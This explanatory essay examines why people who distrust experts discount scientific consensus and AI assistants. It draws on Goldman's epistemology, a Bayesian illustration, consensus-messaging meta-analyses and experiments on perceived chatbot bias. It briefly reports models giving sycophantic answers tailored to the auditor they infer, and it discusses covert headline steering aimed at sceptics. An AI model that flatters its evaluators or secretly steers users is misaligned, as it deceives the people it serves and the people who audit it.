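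Some of the successful attempts to raise trust improved views of scientists' competence, which people doubt least. A text on the long history of climate science led readers to rate climate scientists as more skilled, and scientists who presented both sides of an argument were seen as more expert. Neither result shows that suspicious readers came to think the scientists more honest. The studies are also hard to compare because they used different participants, measures and designs.

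*Strengthening Trust in Climate Scientists in the US* (Pfänder, 2026) describes a new megastudy that should make comparison easier because it tests many interventions at once against the same control group with the same measures. Reviewers chose the 20 interventions from 105 proposals. The control group reads about neckties, baseball or dancing instead. All participants then rate climate scientists from 0 to 100 on twelve questions, three each on competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, according to the megastudy's *Research Design*.

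Several of the texts are about scientists' ability and describe, for example, how they measure and model the climate. Others are about motives. In one, the *Questionnaire* asks participants whether climate scientists are paid to support certain policies, then gives a median salary of $80,060 for environmental scientists and adds that those chosen to work on the US National Climate Assessment are not paid for it. Another is about the profit motive of insurance companies, which even a reader who distrusts every climate scientist may believe in. It explains that these companies use climate projections to set their prices and lose money if the projections are wrong.

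A text on the oil industry attributes distrust to decades of corporate propaganda. A distrustful reader could easily take its reassurance that "you'd be forgiven for feeling that way" to mean that they have been fooled. If the researchers report each component separately, the results should show whether texts about money improve views of scientists' honesty or only their overall ratings.

Three of the 20 interventions are conversations with chatbots. Pfänder gives the example of participants discussing their reasons for distrust with an AI chatbot. This is closer to the parent's situation than any fixed text, because a chatbot can respond to a person's particular suspicion. The researchers also measure whether participants donate to a meteorological society or subscribe to a climate scientist's newsletter. They plan to question the control group and people from the five most effective interventions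 again about a week later.

Pfänder was due to present preliminary results in May 2026, but the team does not appear to have published them yet. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether talking with a chatbot raises trust in scientists more than reading a page of text. Even if it does, that would not show how people judged the chatbot itself, since they might think better of climate scientists but worse of the chatbot that argued for them.

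### An alternative to officials, or their mouthpiece?

People who distrust officials might welcome an AI as an independent source, or they might see it as another channel for the official view. Pollsters have rarely, if ever, compared trust in AI health information between people who trust health agencies and people who do not, so surveys do not yet show which reaction is more common.

General surveys show that AI use is growing while unease continues. AP-NORC found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of US adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and use of AI-powered search results from 7% to 15%. Trust in government information fell over the same two years, but these figures don't establish a link. Chatbots also became better and easier to find, and people may use them for recipes or homework without ever asking about vaccines.

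In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 US adults about AI in health care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. This suggests that most people don't regard AI as a replacement for a doctor, but it doesn't show how they regard AI as a source of information. A person could reasonably object to an AI choosing a child's treatment and still trust it to explain what a study found.

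Many people who have lost faith in health institutions still trust their own health care provider. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, reports on Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys from April 2021 to August 2026. Americans' confidence in their own providers stayed high, while their confidence in US health institutions declined after President Trump's second term began in January 2025. The suggestion to talk to the child's doctor may therefore have been the most acceptable part of the assistant's first reply, if the family has a doctor it trusts.

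The same user may see an assistant in both ways. The parent came to it hoping for an independent answer and changed their mind after reading one reply. Others may decide before they ask, perhaps because they believe ChatGPT favours a political party. A survey could separate these groups by asking people how far they trust health agencies, and then whether they expect a chatbot's answer about vaccines to differ from the government's. Asking how often people use chatbots would not separate them, because a person may use one every day while assuming that it repeats the official line.

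## Why reports of expert agreement carry little weight with people who suspect the experts

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would probably have disagreed if the claim were false. If ten doctors each examine a patient and reach the same diagnosis, the patient has good reason to believe it, because at least one of them would probably have noticed a mistake. But if they all copied the diagnosis from the same file, their agreement gives the patient no more reason to believe it than the file alone does.

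The parent who wrote "Those are exactly the people I don't believe" thinks medical researchers resemble the doctors who copied.

### What makes agreement count

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. The assistant's first reply to the parent relied on the number of experts who agreed and their credentials.

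To show how the number of believers can mislead, Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the subject by asking the followers, however many there are. The same is true if followers agree with the guru only 40% of the time, as long as they are just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

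A distrustful parent may suspect that an assistant would repeat the health agencies' conclusion whether or not it was true. If it would, its reply gives the parent no evidence beyond the agencies' own statements.

Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. An expert can meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by examining a colleague's reasons and finding that the objections to them fail. Goldman thinks laypeople may reasonably presume some independence of this kind among scientists, because scientists tend to criticise one another's work. But he notes that this presumption would fail if scientists' beliefs came entirely from negotiation among themselves and never reflected nature, a view that some readers attribute to the sociologists of science Bruno Latour and Steve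 Woolgar. A parent who thinks "no link" was a political decision holds a similar view about vaccine research.

Goldman is less reassuring about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders then struggle to judge how much weight the experts' agreement deserves. Bias is easier to detect when only some experts have a conflict of interest. He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

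Other philosophers think Goldman is too quick to discount the number of experts who agree. John Pollock suggested to him that people should treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to, which would let a layperson count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that experts in the same field very often influence each other, often through a third person, so laypeople can't safely assume independence.

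Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that opinions add no evidence unless they are independent. He argues that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Suppose a family doctor has never read a vaccine trial, but has stopped relying on several sources that turned out to be wrong. The doctor's opinion on vaccines is not independent, but the doctor's continued reliance on vaccine researchers is some evidence that they are reliable. This may persuade a parent who trusts the doctor's choice of sources, but probably not one who thinks doctors follow health agencies automatically.

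### The same consensus, seen by two users

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much suspecting experts of coordination matters. In this illustration, two users each start by giving a probability of 0.30 to the claim that vaccines do not cause autism. They then hear that experts agree the claim is true.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

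- Independent experts reach the consensus with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The 0.05 allows for honest experts who agree on a mistake or overstate how far they agree, as has sometimes happened.
- Coordinated experts, who take their conclusion from officials or funders, always report the consensus.
- Before hearing about the consensus, the users think coordination is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.
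- Both users accept that the experts do agree.

For a user who rules out coordination, the probability that the claim is true and the experts agree is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The probability that the claim is false and the experts agree is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Since the experts do agree, one of these two cases must hold, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.30 to 0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89.

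The other user gives coordination a probability of 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for independence. This user has four cases to consider.

| Case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, experts coordinated | 0.30 × 0.80 × 1 | 0.240 |
| Claim true, experts independent | 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.95 | 0.057 |
| Claim false, experts coordinated | 0.70 × 0.80 × 1 | 0.560 |
| Claim false, experts independent | 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.05 | 0.007 |

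The results add up to 0.864. The two cases in which the claim is true account for 0.297 of that total, so the user's belief in the claim rises only to 0.297 ÷ 0.864, or 0.34. The two cases with coordinated experts account for 0.800, so the user's belief in coordination rises from 0.80 to 0.800 ÷ 0.864, or 0.93.

Hearing about the consensus has therefore made this user more suspicious, even though the user's arithmetic is correct. The user began by thinking the claim was probably false. Given that belief, independent experts had only a 32% chance of agreeing that the claim was true, while coordinated experts were certain to agree. An assistant that opens with the consensus could strengthen the suspicion that makes the consensus unconvincing.

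Citing more organisations hardly helps to persuade suspicious users. Suppose a second panel reports the same consensus, and that the two panels work independently unless experts are coordinating, in which case the coordination covers both. The trusting user's confidence then rises from 0.89 to 0.99, but the suspicious user's stays at 0.34.

Even mild suspicion makes a large difference. A user who gives coordination a probability of 0.20 ends at 0.63, and one who gives it 0.50 ends at 0.44. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero distinguishes lacking good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity from having good grounds to distrust it. The user who starts at 0.20 may only lack grounds for trust, but the consensus still persuades them much less than it persuades someone who rules coordination out.

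Evidence that users can check for themselves can carry more weight. Suppose the suspicious user looks up whether autism diagnoses fell in a place that stopped using the MMR vaccine and finds that they did not. Suppose also that this finding is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, whether or not the experts are coordinated. Multiplying the total for the true cases by five raises it from 0.297 to 1.485, while the total for the false cases stays at 0.567. The user's belief in the claim rises from 0.34 to 1.485 ÷ 2.052, or 0.72.

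Coordination among experts would explain why they would deny a link regardless of the facts, but not why diagnoses would fail to fall. The user's belief in coordination also drops from 0.93 to 0.86, because independent experts would probably have agreed on a claim that now looks true.

This advantage depends on how much the user can check. If the user also suspects the officials who count the diagnoses, the finding counts for less than a factor of five. Goldman observes that laypeople may be able to check a statement at some times but not at others. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse many years away, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomers were right.

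Laypeople who cannot judge the evidence may still notice whether one expert answers another's objections. Goldman accepts this as a sign, though not proof, of greater expertise, and warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect a practised style. Assistants reply quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, so their fluency is an especially poor guide to their expertise.

### Most people overlook shared sources

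The parent is right to ask whether the experts are independent, and experiments suggest that many people neglect this question. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 US adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones that each cited a different expert. Others read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The rest read one article on each side.

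Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Compared with people who had read one article on each side, ratings were 15 points higher among those who had read four experts and 13 points higher among those who had read four articles citing one expert. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Most participants could identify the experts they had read, so they had not missed the repetition. The result was similar when the researchers presented the articles as essays by students, who could not have checked the claims themselves. People made the mistake even immediately after saying that independent sources were more believable. Later experiments suggest that people make it when they are unsure whether the original sources are independent of each other.

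These participants had little reason to care about Japan's economy or, in the student essays, a Swedish tax. A distrustful user may examine official sources more carefully than they did but be just as careless with sources on the other side. Yousif and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 80% of blogs denying climate change relied on one person who claimed expertise on polar bears but had done no relevant research. An assistant could fairly ask the parent to apply the same test to websites that warn against vaccines.

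### Consensus messages change estimates more than beliefs

A consensus message tells people how much scientists agree. In a typical experiment, one group reads that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, while a control group reads something else. Much of this research draws on the "gateway belief model", in which people who learn that scientists agree adjust their own beliefs, then worry more about the problem, and then become more supportive of public action.

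Researchers usually report the effect as the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The average person who saw the message scores higher than about 54% of the control group if the effect is 0.10, and higher than about 69% if it is 0.50.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus had an effect of 0.55 on people's estimates of scientific agreement, but only 0.12 on their own belief in the scientific facts. Seven preregistered experiments gave a smaller average effect on belief, 0.08, and their results were compatible with no effect. Only two experiments dealt with vaccines, too few for any conclusion about the parent's question.

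Most of this evidence came from the United States and other Western countries. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned them to read a control message, the 97% message, or the 97% message with the added statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis.

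The 97% message had an effect of 0.47 on estimates of scientific agreement. Its effect was 0.06 on belief that climate change is happening, 0.10 on belief that humans are causing it, and 0.05 on worry. The researchers found no clear direct effect on support for public action, and the extended message did no better.

People who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than people who trusted the scientists did. They had started with lower estimates, so they had more room to raise them. Većkalov and colleagues found the same pattern among people on the political right, but suggest that a left-leaning person would probably raise their estimate more than a right-leaning person who started from the same figure.

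These results suggest that distrustful people can take in a consensus message. But the study compared more and less trusting people only on their estimates of what scientists think, which gives little evidence about whether distrustful people changed their own views of the climate. The sample probably also contained few determined sceptics, since about two-thirds of participants had a university degree and, before reading anything, participants estimated on average that 85% of scientists agreed.

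*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) reports three surveys of Polish adults about vaccines. In the first, people who thought more scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe also viewed the vaccines more favourably. This link was weaker among people who distrusted scientists, which makes sense if they give less weight to what scientists think.

In the second study, some participants read that 97% of medical scientists believe COVID-19 vaccines are safe, while the control group read a similar statement about brushing teeth. The vaccine message raised estimates of scientific agreement by about nine percentage points, and about six points remained a week later. People with low trust in scientists again raised their estimates most. But the message did not consistently change how much participants worried about the vaccines, believed they work, or supported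 vaccination policies.

The researchers had removed 134 people who found the message hard to believe, which could have excluded many of the most distrustful. They kept such people in the third study, which had 1,051 participants and a message about effectiveness as well as safety. Again, attitudes and intentions to get vaccinated did not reliably change.

The second study also tested a gentler message, which acknowledged that public opinion about the vaccines was divided before giving the 97% figure. It worked no better than the plain version. Acknowledging the disagreement gave a suspicious reader no new reason to think the scientists were independent.

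A user who suspects scientists of coordinating would respond much as these participants did, accepting that scientists agree but not being persuaded by their agreement. But suspicion cannot be the whole explanation, because consensus messages also do little to change the beliefs of people who trust scientists. Some of these people already hold the belief, and others may have formed their views over many years, so a single sentence is unlikely to change them.

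### Irritation without a backfire

Some researchers worry that consensus messages provoke reactance, in which people may get angry and argue back when someone tries to persuade them. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) describe a long dispute about this in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*. In 2019, Ma and colleagues found that a consensus message produced reactance among climate sceptics, particularly Republicans and Independents, and that those who felt reactance supported climate policy less.

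Van der Linden and colleagues tried to repeat the finding with 6,301 American adults and found no sign that the 97% message caused reactance, even among people who dismissed climate change. Sceptics were more likely to call the message manipulative, whether or not the researchers had shown it to them, so their suspicion probably came from earlier experience or their general view of climate science.

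Chinn and Hart (2021) combined procedures and measures from the competing studies and found that consensus messages did cause reactance, especially among Republicans and people who did not believe that humans were changing the climate. They warned that the messages might harden opposition among the people communicators most want to reach. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the political differences in the results were small.

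To test whether such reactance turns people against the message, Rode and colleagues pooled 20 American samples totaling 19,200 participants. Consensus messages had an average effect of 0.09 on climate attitudes (beliefs, concern and policy support). The effect was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. The plausible range for conservatives ran from almost exactly zero to 0.13, so the data don't support a backfire effect.

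The difference between liberals and conservatives could be due to chance, though 20 samples are too few to rule out a modest real difference. All the experiments date from 2019 or earlier, and the averages could hide particular groups in which reports of expert agreement backfired. Political affiliation is only a rough measure of distrust of scientists.

In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) found that telling people about the scientific consensus changed their beliefs in the short run, but not their support for policy or their willingness to donate money. Many recipients doubted what the message said about scientists' views. These doubters thought scientists were less certain about climate change than the control group did. This doesn't show that the message backfired, because the researchers identified the doubters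 by their reaction to it, and they may have held that view beforehand.

A message can also irritate someone without changing their belief in either direction. In their third study, Czarnek and Kossowska asked participants whether the message had annoyed them, made them feel that others were imposing opinions on them, or made them think of reasons to disagree. The vaccine message may have increased these reactions, but there was no evidence that this made it less effective. Participants also found it less credible than the message about brushing teeth, rating them 3.29 and 3.83 out of 5 on average.

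The lack of a backfire may be enough for someone designing a public health poster, but an assistant that irritates users could still make them feel unfairly treated. Few of these experiments asked whether people would go back to the source of the message for advice.

### How far sceptics' own beliefs move

The best available estimate of the effect on conservatives is very small, at 0.06 standard deviations. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be less than a tenth of a point. There are fewer estimates for people who specifically distrust scientists, and the Polish results suggest that the effect on their views of vaccines may be close to zero.

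Longer texts may do somewhat better with sceptics, at least on some beliefs. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers randomly assigned climate sceptics to read one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or a control article. In the final sample of 935 people, the climate articles had an effect of 0.23 on beliefs about the urgency of climate change, but only 0.07 on an index that also covered policy support, personal action and donations. The comparison with consensus messages is rough because the articles varied in content and the study measured different beliefs. Researchers have also examined how citing experts relates to belief change in conversations with an AI, where the user can reply.

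Small average effects can still matter when a message costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that highlighting the scientific consensus increases support for public action on climate change. In the model, this increase comes through a series of smaller changes in belief and worry, which may be why the 27-country test found no clear direct effect on support.

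The strongest evidence that consensus messages can change behaviour comes from a large field study in the Czech Republic. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* reports that significantly more people got vaccinated against COVID-19 after learning how widely doctors trusted the vaccine. Many people trust doctors more than they trust health agencies, and the message may also have corrected a mistaken belief that doctors were divided.

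Explaining what a consensus is may also help on some topics. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes an experiment in which van Stekelenburg's team first explained what "scientific consensus" means and then told people what most scientists think. This corrected misconceptions about the safety of genetically modified food but was less effective on climate change.

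People tend to trust fields in which they think researchers agree. Pfänder and Mercier (2025), in *The French trust more the sciences they perceive as precise and consensual*, surveyed 1,012 people in France about biology, physics, climate science, economics and sociology. Within each field, each additional point of perceived agreement on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more trust in its researchers. Perceived precision had a slightly stronger association with trust.

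Pfänder and Mercier's survey can't show that perceived agreement produces trust. They acknowledge that people who already trust a field may credit it with agreement and precision because both are good qualities. They suggest that communicators could present more of scientists' precise findings, such as the estimate that Earth's average temperature has ranged from 11°C to 36°C over the past 485 million years. A reader who suspects the researchers of inventing their results would still need a way to check such a figure.

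## How perceived political bias affects persuasion and continued use

A user who trusts scientists may still discount an assistant's account of their work because the assistant seems to favour the other political side. Perceived bias is the belief that an assistant favours one side, whether or not it does. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have argued that its output may reproduce group biases in the human writing it learned from. DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, studied how such accusations affect an assistant's ability to correct mistaken beliefs.

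An earlier study compared the reactions of people who said they considered AI neutral with those of people who said they didn't, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore warned a randomly chosen group of participants to make them suspect that AI was not neutral.

### The Leiden experiment

The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 US adults from an online panel. Each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject:

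- The federal government should balance its budget in hard times, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every immigrant who takes a job leaves one job fewer for citizens.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

These beliefs are common (93% of the people first recruited held at least one), and the researchers chose them so that they would not all suit one party. Participants rated their agreement with one belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

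What differed between the four groups was the screen they saw before the conversation.

| Group | What participants read first | Average fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about bias | 1.20 |
| General warning | No AI system is perfectly neutral, though companies try to reduce bias | Almost the same as the control group |
| Light partisan warning | ChatGPT's training data favour the other party's side | 0.93 |
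| Strong partisan warning | The same, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.86 |

Republicans in the last group read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both accounts were true, and each came with a real photograph of Altman beside a politician from the other party.

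The strong warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%, and the light warning cut it by 23%. Nearly three quarters of the average persuasive effect remained even after an explicit warning that the speaker was on the other side. The share of participants who reversed their view completely, either by dropping the mistaken belief or by switching to the economists' position, was 34.4% in the control group and 22.1% after the strong warning.

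Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings increased this suspicion in both parties, and the remaining difference between them could have been due to chance. The warnings also made ChatGPT less persuasive to both parties by similar amounts. Reactions were not noticeably stronger among strong partisans or among people who already distrusted chatbots.

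Participants who had read the strong warning stayed engaged in the conversation. They wrote more than the control group and, according to an AI model that compared pairs of transcripts, argued more. There was little sign that they became more dismissive. The parent also argued back, and an assistant can respond to objections only while the user stays in the conversation.

The warnings had a smaller effect on whether people wanted to repeat the experience. Participants who had seen the strong warning said they were less likely to use ChatGPT again to challenge their political and economic opinions. They scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than the control group, which puts the average warned participant below about 58% of that group. Their general trust in chatbots fell by half as much. Participants who said they were unlikely to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again might still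 use it for other things.

### Why a general warning made no difference

People who read the general warning ended up within 0.02 standard deviations of the control group. The experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 0.13 standard deviations, but that is still smaller than the strong partisan warning's effect of 0.22.

One possible reason is that people given a general warning do not know which way to correct. A user who has read that an assistant leans right can explain away its argument against rent control, much as a user who suspects scientists of coordinating can explain away their agreement. But if the assistant errs sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, the user cannot tell whether bias produced the argument.

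DiGiuseppe and Robison instead favor the explanation that the partisan warning leads people to defend their side against an opponent. The extra arguing fits this explanation, as does their finding that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. For example, a Republican who supported rent control might have read that ChatGPT leaned left, then received an argument from ChatGPT against rent control, which is more popular on the left. Left-wing bias is very unlikely to have produced that argument, so the warning should have made it more believable. If the warning made it less persuasive anyway, the participant was probably reacting to which side ChatGPT was on rather than estimating its likely errors.

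The general warning was also gentler. It mentioned the companies' efforts to reduce bias and called the replies "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth", which may have reassured some readers. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming a side. It does suggest that an assistant can admit it can be wrong, as most chatbots already do in small print, without becoming less persuasive.

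The study has several limits, some of which DiGiuseppe and Robison point out. It covered a single short conversation, with one family of models and an American online sample. Participants rated their beliefs immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted. The researchers also didn't ask whether the assistant had treated people fairly.

Applying the result to vaccines takes some guesswork. The parent has distrusted health agencies for years, while many participants had distrusted a company for only a few minutes, after reading a paragraph on a screen. Long-held distrust might well reduce persuasion more. But the model in the experiment was instructed to persuade people, and an assistant that simply answers a question may provoke less resistance.

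### When a chatbot's politics matter little

A second set of experiments, reported by He, Horne and Nevo (2026) in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had more reassuring results. The researchers built two chatbots from the same model and told one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. They restricted the first to left-leaning news outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the second to right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also consulted fact-checking sites where they could. Across the experiments, 705 Americans rated how far they trusted political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated the headline again.

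Participants' trust in a headline rose by about one point when the chatbot correctly called it true and fell by about 0.8 points when the chatbot correctly called it false. Most participants could tell which way each chatbot leaned politically, but this made little difference to how far they followed its judgments.

True headlines that favoured the other party were the exception. In the first study, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in these headlines rose less when participants thought the chatbot was also far from them politically. This exception matters more here than the overall average, because distrustful users are in a similar position when an assistant they see as being on the other side tells them something accurate but unwelcome.

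Differences between the studies help reconcile their results. The Leiden participants were defending an opinion they had just endorsed, whereas most people have little invested in a headline they saw a minute ago. He and colleagues also listed the outlets without any warning and let participants draw their own conclusions. Their study shows that a friendly and an unfriendly chatbot do about equally well at checking headlines. Because it had no unslanted chatbot for comparison, it doesn't show how well either would do against one that users considered neutral.

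Some people may even prefer a machine's verdict. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Horne in which people with little trust in news organisations responded more to warning labels from an AI than to labels from other sources. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) reports that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional methods to stop Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans.

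Participants followed the chatbots' mistakes almost as readily as their correct verdicts. When the chatbots wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about a point.

### How users rate the slant of leading models

The Leiden warnings told people that ChatGPT was biased, but many Americans perceive bias in most leading models just from reading their answers, without any warning. For *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 US respondents, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The respondents did not know which model had written which answer, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

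*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which was close to neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest perceived left-leaning slant.

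Hall describes a repeat of the exercise with models released by late summer 2025 in *AI's Political Architecture*. Grok now came out as the most left-leaning of all, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant. Republicans, Democrats and independents each gave higher marks for quality to answers they considered unslanted, including over answers that leaned their own way. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta and to the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z, on unrelated matters.)

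Grok's rating is odd given its reputation, but raters judged the replies without seeing the assistants' names. A user choosing an assistant sees Grok's name first and connects it with whatever they have heard about Musk. Perceived bias in everyday use may therefore depend as much on the brand as on the replies.

### What the ratings can show about actual bias

The ratings are good evidence of how answers come across to Americans. They are hard to dismiss as partisan complaints, because even Democrats see a lean towards their own side. But they cannot show how far a model departs from a correct position, because most of these topics don't have one. For example, one question was whether to abolish the death penalty, and people who agree on all the facts about executions can still disagree about that.

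For the same reason, we can learn little about vaccines from the ratings. Westwood and colleagues chose topics that depend mainly on values, and they don't think their raters were mistaking plain facts for political slant. Later research would have to test whether people do that on questions with clear answers. Hall told Harrison that just adopting the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as biased. If so, the assistant's first reply to the parent would have sounded political to some readers before it cited anyone.

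Prompting a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, and Republicans then expressed modestly more interest in using it. The neutral answers contained more words like "complex", "balance" and "sides". One Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty ended by saying that there was no widespread consensus. That is accurate for the death penalty, but the same phrases in a reply about vaccines and autism would be false balance. A developer who trained an assistant to be rated less slanted on every topic would make it worse on settled science.

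Hall gives an example of misplaced neutrality. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall wants models to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, and to set out the competing views when the question depends on values.

Tests that don't rely on users' impressions also have problems. The Washington Post asked six leading models political questions, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative site Gab, leaned left more often than not.

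*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* tried to replicate that test with only the questions on which each party had substantial support for its side's answer. GPT-5.5 then gave purely left-wing arguments 15.8% of the time and arguments from both sides 81.1% of the time, nearly the reverse of the newspaper's result. Claude Opus 4.8 gave purely left-wing answers 38.0% of the time under the newspaper's conditions, and 16.7% once the replication removed the length limit. A model limited to a sentence or two has to leave something out, and the newspaper's limit may have made those omissions look like bias.

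Researchers often measure political bias by giving models a fixed questionnaire, which tends to place them on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) show in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models partly adapt their answers to the kind of person they infer is testing them. Some of the measured slant is therefore sycophancy, and a user whose messages suggest other politics may see a different slant.

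Companies often use AI models to judge political bias, which adds another source of disagreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes two grading models that seemed to weigh the same instructions differently, with Claude putting more weight on whether both sides received equally substantial answers. Hall objects that the public is unlikely to trust a company that evaluates its own models, and that AI grades often differ from Americans' impressions.

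### Avoidance, and headlines rewritten for sceptics

People who expect to disagree with a source may never open it, so it neither persuades nor irritates them. Experiments that assign everyone a conversation cannot detect this avoidance. Climate sceptics often avoid news about climate science in this way. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon tried to reach them by changing only the headlines.

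Researchers asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to write headlines that were true to each article but did not contradict the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies". The model needed close supervision. Of 58 rewritten headlines, the researchers dropped 11 because they did not change sceptics' expectations of the article, and a professional fact-checker rejected 19 more as not relevant or accurate enough.

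About 2,000 Americans then used a mock social media feed that mixed climate stories with other science news. They voted each headline up or down, bookmarked ten to read later, and read one of their bookmarked climate articles in full. Roughly a quarter were sceptics, who either thought climate change had mostly natural causes or denied that it was happening.

With the new headlines, sceptics upvoted climate stories 11 percentage points more often and bookmarked them 7 points more often. As the researchers had predicted, the rewording affected sceptics significantly more than people who accepted human-caused climate change. But among sceptics alone, the rise in bookmarks could have been due to chance, and bookmarking is a better sign than upvoting that someone intends to read a story. Headlines worked best when they made sceptics expect to agree with the article and not regret opening it.

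Reading an article moved participants' beliefs towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100. The shift was about the same under either kind of headline, so rewording may bring more sceptics to an article but does not make it more convincing. There were also some signs that sceptics regretted bookmarking an article more when a reworded headline had led them to do so.

That regret lends some support to the objection that the rewording is covert steering. The reader sees a headline chosen for people with their beliefs and does not know that another version exists. One original headline began by stating that climate science is sound and added that a satellite timelapse does not disprove sea level rise. The new version stated that, according to experts, satellite images alone cannot detect the rise. A fact-checker approved the new headline, but a sceptic could easily open the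 article expecting support for their view and find the opposite. Bago and colleagues accept that people may see the method as manipulative, and that it could backfire if sceptics took it for ideological targeting.

In the method's defence, every headline is aimed at someone. Bago and colleagues argue that newsrooms already write climate stories for readers who accept the science, so the originals were not neutral either. A publisher could also run both versions in public without identifying who is a sceptic. What remains troubling is the secrecy. A distrustful user who found out that an assistant had chosen its opening because it had classed them as a sceptic would have new evidence for their suspicion, and it would be correct. An assistant can take the useful part of the finding without hiding anything, for instance by starting with the question the user actually asked and leaving out declarations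 that the science is settled. (Whether persuasion survives when people know that an AI is trying to change their minds is a separate matter, which researchers have tested with conspiracy beliefs.)

### Grok and the partisan choice of assistant

When people can choose, many pick a chatbot from their own political side. In their second study, He and colleagues described the outlets each chatbot used and let participants choose between them. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one, while more than a third chose the left-leaning one.

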